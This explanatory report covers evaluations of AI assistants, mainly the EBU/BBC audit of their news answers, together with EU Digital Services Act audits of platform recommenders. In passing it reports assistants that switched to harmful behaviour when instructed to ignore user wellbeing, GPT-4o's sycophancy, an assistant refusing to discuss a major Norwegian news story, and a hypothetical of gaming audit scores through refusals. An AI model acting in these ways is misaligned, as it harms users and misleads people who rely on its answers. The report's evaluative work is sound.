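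*HumaneBench*, from the group Building Humane Technology, covers 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking about skipping meals to lose weight. Three AI models judge the responses. The group tested each assistant with its normal settings, with an instruction to put wellbeing first and with an instruction to disregard it. Roughly two-thirds of the assistants switched to harmful behaviour when told to disregard wellbeing. A good score with normal settings is therefore weak evidence of how an assistant will behave inside another company's app, where the developer writes the instructions.

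AI judges are cheap and can grade thousands of answers in the same way, but someone has to check their grades against people's, and people disagree about wellbeing. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries on criteria for assessing long conversations. It later asked clinicians to rate answers about mental health and emotional reliance, and reported in October 2025 that they agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

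Two clinicians who each approved 70 per cent of answers at random would agree on 58 per cent of them. The real clinicians agreed more often than that but still disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, so a difference of a few points between two assistants may depend on who did the judging.

Agreement among AI judges is less reassuring than agreement among clinicians. If developers trained all the judges partly on human approval, the judges may all favor warm, validating answers and give high scores to the fault the benchmark should detect. *HumaneBench* uses judges from three companies, which helps only if the companies' models have different biases. Factual accuracy is easier to judge because a person can compare an answer with its source. Public broadcasters have used this method to test assistants' answers about the news.

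## Public broadcasters' audit of AI assistants

Journalists can check the facts in an AI assistant's answer, such as who the pope is, more easily than clinicians can agree on whether the answer is good for someone's wellbeing. One of the largest checks of this kind is the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 public service broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged 2,709 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers.

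The assistants generated all of these answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced both.

### How the broadcasters ran the test

The organisers began with questions that people had typed into search engines and kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered. These ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" They did not choose questions to provoke errors. They had to settle the list well in advance, so it contained few breaking stories, which assistants tend to handle badly. Some broadcasters added local questions, but these do not count towards the headline figures.

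Each broadcaster put the questions to the free version of each assistant, starting with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible". Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their websites, and they lifted the blocks for the test. Then 271 journalists rated the answers without being told which assistant had written them. They used five criteria:

1. **Accuracy**, including the accuracy of direct quotes
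2. **Sourcing**, or whether the sources given support the claims
3. **Opinion and fact**, or whether the answer makes clear which is which
4. **Editorialisation**, or whether the assistant adds a judgement of its own that readers might attribute to the broadcaster
5. **Context**, or whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer

For each criterion, a journalist could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant issue with accuracy was one that could materially mislead the reader.

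### Results for May and June 2025

The table gives the percentage of answers with a significant issue. Some figures are calculated from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 | 45 |
| Sourcing | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 | 31 |
| Factual accuracy, without quotes | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
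| Direct quotes (answers with quotes only) | 11 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| Context | 10 | 23 | 13 | 10 | 14 |
| Opinion and fact | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Editorialisation (answers using the broadcaster's content only) | 4 | 3 | 11 | 7 | 6 |

Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant issue would have been much lower, at about 34 per cent. Gemini gave no link to a specific article or programme in 42 per cent of its answers. It ranks last on the overall measure even though it made the fewest significant factual errors. Accuracy is a more useful measure for someone who mainly wants to know how often an answer could mislead them about the facts. Including problems with quotes, 20 per cent of all answers had a significant accuracy problem.

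Some errors were obvious. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that Francis was the current pope, then gave the date of his death. Perplexity invented two quotes about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors and rewrote a third. Errors of context were harder to spot. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to its source, scientists had enough information to study only 29 of the 219, and climate change had intensified 25 of those.

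The results also depended on the choice of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 per cent of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48 per cent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. The 2,709 answers cover only 30 questions, so a different 30 could have produced quite a different headline figure.

### Comparing the two rounds

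The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024 and published the results in February 2025. According to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*, 45 BBC journalists rated answers to 100 questions on seven criteria and found significant issues in 51 per cent of the answers. Tobitt (2025) reported in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that the figure was more than 60 per cent for Gemini and just above 40 per cent for Perplexity.

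Because the later study covered many more countries, the fairest comparison uses only the BBC's own set of answers, 362 in the first round and 237 in the second. The share with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent, too large a change to put down to chance. The share with accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, which could be chance. The first round used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity and the second used free ones, so the comparison may understate how much those three improved. But the second round had fewer breaking stories, which probably made it easier.

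The EBU hoped to repeat the research regularly, but no repeat with newer models appears to have been published by early December 2026. One likely reason is the time required, since journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The same article puts the share of people who use chatbots for news at 10 per cent, up from 7 per cent in 2025.

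Other tests from 2026 examined how AI systems handle misinformation. NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot identified the falsehood. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse. By contrast, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims, even after it had published articles about them.

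### How far to trust the ratings

The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 per cent at one broadcaster to 67 per cent at another. Each broadcaster rated only about 120 answers, but if the true rate had been 45 per cent at every broadcaster, most of their results would still have fallen between 36 and 54 per cent. The assistants may have done worse in some languages, or some newsrooms may have been stricter. The EBU acknowledges both possibilities, but its report gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

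With fairly little extra work, the broadcasters could have measured how closely their journalists' ratings agreed. The BBC, Canada's CBC, Germany's international broadcaster DW and NPR all tested the assistants in English, so each could have rated a sample of the others' answers without translation. This would have been especially useful because each journalist rated only about ten answers on average and had little time to develop a consistent standard.

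Project teams checked the ratings, but mainly those where journalists had already identified significant issues. These checks can remove false alarms but can't find errors that everyone missed, so they probably lowered the headline figure.

The instruction to use a particular broadcaster's sources may have raised the rate of sourcing errors. In 54 per cent of its answers, Gemini attributed information incorrectly or in a way that readers could not verify, with phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources". The EBU suggests that Gemini may have followed the instruction only by naming the broadcaster, without using its content. Few ordinary users start a question with such an instruction, so some of these failures might not occur in normal use.

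The study also lacks a baseline, because nobody rated search results or the broadcasters' own bulletins on the same scale. The EBU accepts that all media organisations sometimes make such errors. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*, for example, reported that ChatGPT had named Francis as pope "several months after his death", but the test had ended seven weeks after he died. NPR's comparison with search engines is more useful in this respect, because people who stop using a chatbot will get their news somewhere else.

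The EBU's figures exclude refusals, so companies that optimised for them could improve their scores by making assistants refuse hard questions. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and 37 answers have significant issues. If it refuses the 20 hardest questions, including 15 of those 37, its rate falls to 22 out of 80, or 27.5 per cent. Excluding refusals hardly affected the 2025 results, because the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. A future audit should still report refusals beside the error rate, partly because some refusals are themselves failures. Copilot, for example, refused to discuss a doctor accused of abusing patients in a small Norwegian town, one of Norway's biggest stories of the year.

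### The auditors' stake in the result

The broadcasters were judging companies that use their journalism and may take some of their audience. CBC/Radio-Canada is also one of the media organisations suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In the report, the EBU asked for more control over broadcasters' content, prominent links to that content and attention from regulators. Unlike politicians, who can punish the broadcasters they fund, the EBU has no power to punish the companies it audits, but it would benefit if others acted on its findings.

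This interest is easiest to see in the publicity. The title of the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) puts the rate of misrepresentation at 45 per cent. But that figure includes answers whose only fault was a missing link or too little background. Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15 per cent misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy. That is still a serious error rate, and it would have been enough to show the problem.

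The broadcasters' stake also affected what their journalists looked for. They recorded editorialisation only where readers might blame their own organisation for it. ARD's evaluator objected when Gemini wrote, in an answer it attributed to ARD's news, that it was "crucial to limit the rise in global temperatures". A broadcaster with a duty of impartiality has reason to object to this, but many readers would not consider it a fault.

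The errors were still real. Francis, for example, was dead regardless of who asked about him. The EBU also published enough counts for outsiders to recalculate its figures and find the ones that favour Gemini, which is much more than Prescott's memo offered about the BBC. The companies have said little in public about particular findings. Reuters sought their comments in October 2025, and the resulting story in The News International drew on earlier statements by Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. DW quoted OpenAI's reply to the BBC's first study, in which OpenAI stressed its support for publishers.

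Independent raters could keep the broadcasters' expertise while reducing the conflict of interest. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), an academic study, tested chatbots using BBC reporting, without the BBC's involvement or endorsement. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a benchmark run by fact-checkers, who have less to lose when a chatbot replaces a visit to a broadcaster's website.

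### A specification for a good news answer

The EBU and the BBC also published a guide for developers, the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Under its four main criteria, an answer should be accurate, provide the necessary context, separate opinion from fact and show where its information comes from. The toolkit lists 38 ways an answer can fail, under these and a few other headings, and gives real examples of most. These failures include presenting old information as current, inventing a causal link, altering a quote and citing a page that doesn't support the claim.

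When asked "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", some assistants mentioned that the toll might exceed 10,000, based on an early estimate by the US Geological Survey. An answer that met the standard would give the latest confirmed toll with its date and a link. If it mentioned the estimate, it would explain, as the Spanish broadcaster RTVE suggested, that a forecasting model had given a 35 per cent chance of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths.

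Developers could turn most of the 38 failures into tests that outsiders could also run. The list is less useful as a training objective because it does not rank the failures. Fourteen concern sourcing and eight concern factual accuracy apart from quotes, so a developer who counted every failure equally would give sourcing more weight than factual accuracy. Avoiding one failure can also cause another, since a short answer may lack context and a long one with many links may overwhelm the reader. The EBU asks what level of performance would be "good enough" but does not answer the question.

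The four requirements apply to the answer, which is an output. They don't measure whether the person who asked now understands the tariffs or the earthquake, which is the kind of outcome the BBC's first public purpose describes.

### The broadcasters' own assistants

The EBU has built an assistant called Neo, partly because of concerns about the quality, bias and transparency of commercial chatbots. Noir (2025), in *EBU Neo*, describes its aim as providing relevant and trustworthy news in an engaging way. Neo uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them:

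1. Neo checks that the question is appropriate and about the news, and notes any period it refers to.
2. It searches for articles by keyword and by meaning.
3. It grades the articles for relevance and ranks them.
4. A language model writes an answer from the best ones, with links.

The EBU's version of Neo draws on more than 3.9 million articles by its members. Swedish Radio does not let AI companies collect its content. In February 2025 it launched a version that answers only from its own journalism. JournalismAI's *Beyond blue links* reports that Switzerland's SwissInfo and Latvia's LSM also use Neo, and that editors can learn from the questions it fails to answer. This is a sensible use of the data, since a question nobody can answer from the archive may point to a story nobody has covered.

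Limiting an assistant's sources should prevent some of the failures in the audit, such as Gemini's use of an eBay listing in an answer about Chinese exports. But a model can still misread a good article or rely on an old one. Copilot, for example, told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. An assistant confined to one broadcaster also inherits the gaps in that broadcaster's coverage.

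No public evaluation appears to show how often Neo is wrong. Noir reports that Swedish Radio's users asked almost 10,000 questions in a month and that half of the responses got four or five stars. The developers used this feedback to improve the system. But star ratings measure approval, like the thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o worse. A listener who asks how many people died in an earthquake usually can't tell whether the answer is out of date.

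The Decoder criticised ChatEurope, a news chatbot that DW helped to develop, soon after its launch for "outdated and incorrect answers". DW replied that the team had been testing and refining the chatbot ever since to make its answers accurate and helpful, and had learned a lot about limiting hallucinations. No error rate appears to be public for ChatEurope either.

The EBU already has the questions, criteria and trained journalists to test Neo and ChatEurope. It could add both to the next round without telling the raters which answers came from either one, and have people from outside its membership check a random sample of the ratings.

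## What European law makes platforms audit

The EBU's journalists had to test AI assistants without access to the companies' internal data, and the companies were free to ignore the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors more power. It requires the largest online services to pay for an independent audit every year, give the auditor access to relevant data, publish the report and explain how they will respond. These duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them.

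Six articles of the law matter most for recommenders:

| Article | What the company must do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommenders in plain language, and let users switch between any options it offers | How much detail is enough |
| 34 | Assess "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them | How to measure a risk |
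| 35 | Reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the recommender | What counts as effective |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Which tests the auditor runs |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling the user | Which version is the default |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data | How easy access must be |

Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, children and users' wellbeing. None of the articles describes what a good feed would achieve.

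### One platform and two auditors

FTI Consulting carried out X's *Independent Audit* (2024) from March to August 2024, and X paid for it. The team included a machine learning specialist, but FTI reported that X's concerns about commercial and legal privilege had limited the evidence in some areas.

FTI wanted X to carry out a full risk assessment of each recommender, which meant defining the recommender's purpose, choosing metrics for its effectiveness and monitoring its risks continuously. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It cited the Commission's own investigation, uncertainty about what the law required and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). X then hired a different firm, BDO, for the second round of audits.

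| Duty | FTI, 2023-24 | BDO, 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main parameters | Explanation unclear and incomplete | Positive |
| Let users choose between feeds | Met | Positive |
| Assess systemic risks | Late and not rigorous enough | No opinion |
| Reduce systemic risks | Measures ineffective | No opinion |
| Offer a version without profiling | Met for all recommenders but one | Positive or positive with comments |
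| Give approved researchers data | Process ready, no requests yet | Design of process checked, no requests reported |

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) lists the tests behind each conclusion. For Article 27, BDO questioned the company, read the published explanations, judged their language plain, and checked that users could switch between the "For You" and "Following" tabs. FTI had wanted the explanations in X's terms and conditions, but BDO accepted a link to the explanations. X may have improved them, but part of the change between audits probably comes from the auditors' different standards.

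BDO describes no test that compared the explanations with the posts people received. Bekavac and Mayer had only X's published code, but an official auditor could have asked for the ranking weights in use and checked them against X's public account of its priorities.

BDO gave no opinion on ten duties because the Commission was investigating X over them. It argued that it could not design adequate tests without seeing the evidence behind the Commission's case. FTI had faced the same obstacle and reached conclusions anyway. Albert points out that BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions in such cases, so X could have predicted what BDO would do. The law allows a change of auditor, and regular rotation can protect independence, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace a critical one. In X's case, the most serious findings did not appear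 in the next report.

### What the auditors test

Other platforms' audits were not much more thorough. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the first-round audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accounting firm EY, which audited the first three, looked at YouTube's recommendations before and after changing a user's options. It concluded that the options influenced the recommendations but gave no figure for the size of the effect. On Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed that the options existed and were easy to reach.

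KPMG, TikTok's auditor, said it could not tell whether the options had worked properly throughout the year, because it lacked evidence about all the changes to the recommender. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor acknowledged such limits, while other platforms passed despite similar gaps in the evidence. The researchers saw only the public versions of the reports, so the confidential annexes may contain better tests. Still, an auditor who wants to keep a client has little reason to disclose gaps in its evidence as KPMG did.

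The overall opinions are even less informative, because a single negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) reports that the company's five designated services met 331 of 352 duties in EY's second audit, yet all five received a negative overall opinion. One of Google Maps' failures was not publishing a policy in every official EU language. X also received a negative overall opinion in 2024, when FTI found that its measures did not reduce systemic risks.

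In its outstanding comment on Google's recommenders under Article 27, EY wanted Google Maps to name "recency" as a parameter instead of referring to users' "preferences and past activities". On systemic risk, EY asked Google to document its risk scores well enough for an auditor to recalculate them. That is useful, but a company can calculate a risk score correctly without reducing the risk.

KPMG (2026) found that the share of positive conclusions across all platforms rose from 72 to 79 per cent between the two rounds, while the negative share fell from 11 to 6 per cent. These figures and the "positive with comments" category add up to 100 per cent in both rounds, so they seem to leave out withheld opinions. If so, X's change of auditor is part of the reason the figures improved. A third round covers 2025-26, but no reports from it appear to have been published by early December 2026.

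### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission can investigate a company itself, without relying on the auditors, and fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, the maximum fine could be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for in 2025.

On 6 February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay and the highly personalised recommender. The Commission was concerned that constantly rewarding users with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them.

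Preliminary findings on the protection of minors followed in July, and on 6 November the Commission issued preliminary findings on how TikTok ranks videos. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects that the more people interact with one kind of video, the more of it they get, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major social platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials also said TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but had neither analysed them properly nor set adequate safeguards.

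TikTok can still respond to the evidence, and the Commission appears to have made no final decision on any of the three sets of findings as of early December 2026. The audits contributed little here. In the first round, KPMG withheld its opinion on TikTok's systemic risk duties because the Commission was already investigating.

One of the Commission's concerns is that TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos after a user presses "Not interested" (Loupia, 2026, *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs*). This would be easy to test. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to simulate users and record how the algorithm responds. An auditor could set up 200 accounts that watch weight-loss videos to the end, then have half of them press the button. If such videos later made up 28 per cent of the feed for the accounts that pressed it and 30 per cent for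 the rest, the button would barely work, however good the documentation was. An auditor would still need research with real people to establish harms such as depression, which simulated accounts can't measure.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that quick fixes will not be enough and that platforms need binding design rules. Fixed rules would be easier to audit than a duty to take "effective" measures. But a ban on infinite scroll would not change how TikTok ranks videos, so it could still recommend the same sad ones.

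### ChatGPT under the same duties

On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to be designated under the DSA. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), so no audit exists yet.

The Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) put its search function's EU users at 159.1 million, more than three times the threshold. The duties clearly apply to that function, but how far they apply to conversations that involve no search is less clear. Harm to users' mental wellbeing is one of the listed risks, so a risk assessment should probably cover sycophancy like GPT-4o's. But someone who asks ChatGPT whether to leave their partner may not be using a search engine in the legal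 sense.

Grok comes under the law by another route, as an assistant built into X. By February 2026 the Commission was examining whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission had also extended its existing case on X's recommenders.

### Harms without an aim

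The main criticism of the law is that companies largely define the standards they are audited against. According to BDO's report, X is responsible for "making interpretations, and developing benchmarks, as needed". Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and had matched each risk with a measure to reduce it. The law firm Slaughter and May describes Articles 34 and 35 as relying on "self-incrimination", because companies must explain why their own products are dangerous.

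Platforms have obvious reasons to leave things out of their risk assessments. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* compared Meta's and TikTok's European assessments with internal documents from American lawsuits. Both companies had studied how features that maximise engagement contribute to prolonged use and risks to minors, but their European reports concentrated on harmful content. The civil society groups Liberties and EPD found that platforms' reports list many safeguards without baseline figures or measurable outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards work.

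The Commission could fix much of this without changing the law's aims by setting common benchmarks and requiring behavioural tests. But a feed could pass even a perfect audit of harms without showing users anything informative about their local council, because the law does not require platforms to keep users informed.

Adding such a requirement would be dangerous, because a state that writes the objective for every large feed gains influence over whether people see what its critics post. If the law told platforms to promote social cohesion, a minister could call a protest movement divisive and press them to demote its posts without removing any. The British state writes the BBC's purposes, but people who dislike the result can get their news elsewhere. They would have fewer alternatives if every large platform had the same objective.

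This is a good argument against a state-written objective, though the existing list carries some of the same risk, because "negative effects on civic discourse" is vague enough for the same minister to use. It is much weaker against measurement, since a rule that TikTok must publish how often it shows weight-loss videos to teenagers doesn't favour anyone's opinions. The argument also doesn't rule out FTI's recommendation that X define the purpose of each recommender and measure its effectiveness. X would choose the aim and an auditor would check the results. X might choose an easy aim, but the public could see what it was.

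### "Better Feeds" and long-term value

Letting users choose the aim is another way to keep the state from choosing it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by researchers and policy experts, proposes that feeds serve long-term user value, which the institute's *Better Feeds EU Policy Brief 2025* defines as outcomes that match people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences". Platforms would have to disclose their designs in detail, offer better choices and defaults, and assess their long-term effects using surveys and other data besides engagement.

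Suppose a platform randomly assigns users to two versions of its feed. After six months, people with version A spend 50 minutes a day on it, and 55 per cent are glad of how they spend that time. People with version B spend 42 minutes, and 68 per cent are glad. Under the DSA, the company could keep A if it had properly assessed and reduced the risks. A model bill from the institute would require default settings that optimise for long-term value, which favours B. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, the bill would also require platforms to take all reasonable steps to follow the preferences users express. TikTok, for example, would have to act on what users tell it through the "Not interested" button.

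Engagement and long-term value overlap. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. They often are, but as with ChatGPT, return visits alone can't show it.

Long-term user value covers only the benefit to the individual user, so like the stated preferences in Milli's study, it can leave out the people a feed insults. The company being audited could also skew the survey through its wording or sample. "Do you enjoy the app?" and "Do you wish you used the app less?" could lead to opposite conclusions about the same feed, so an auditor should settle the wording and draw the sample before the company knows which version is performing better.
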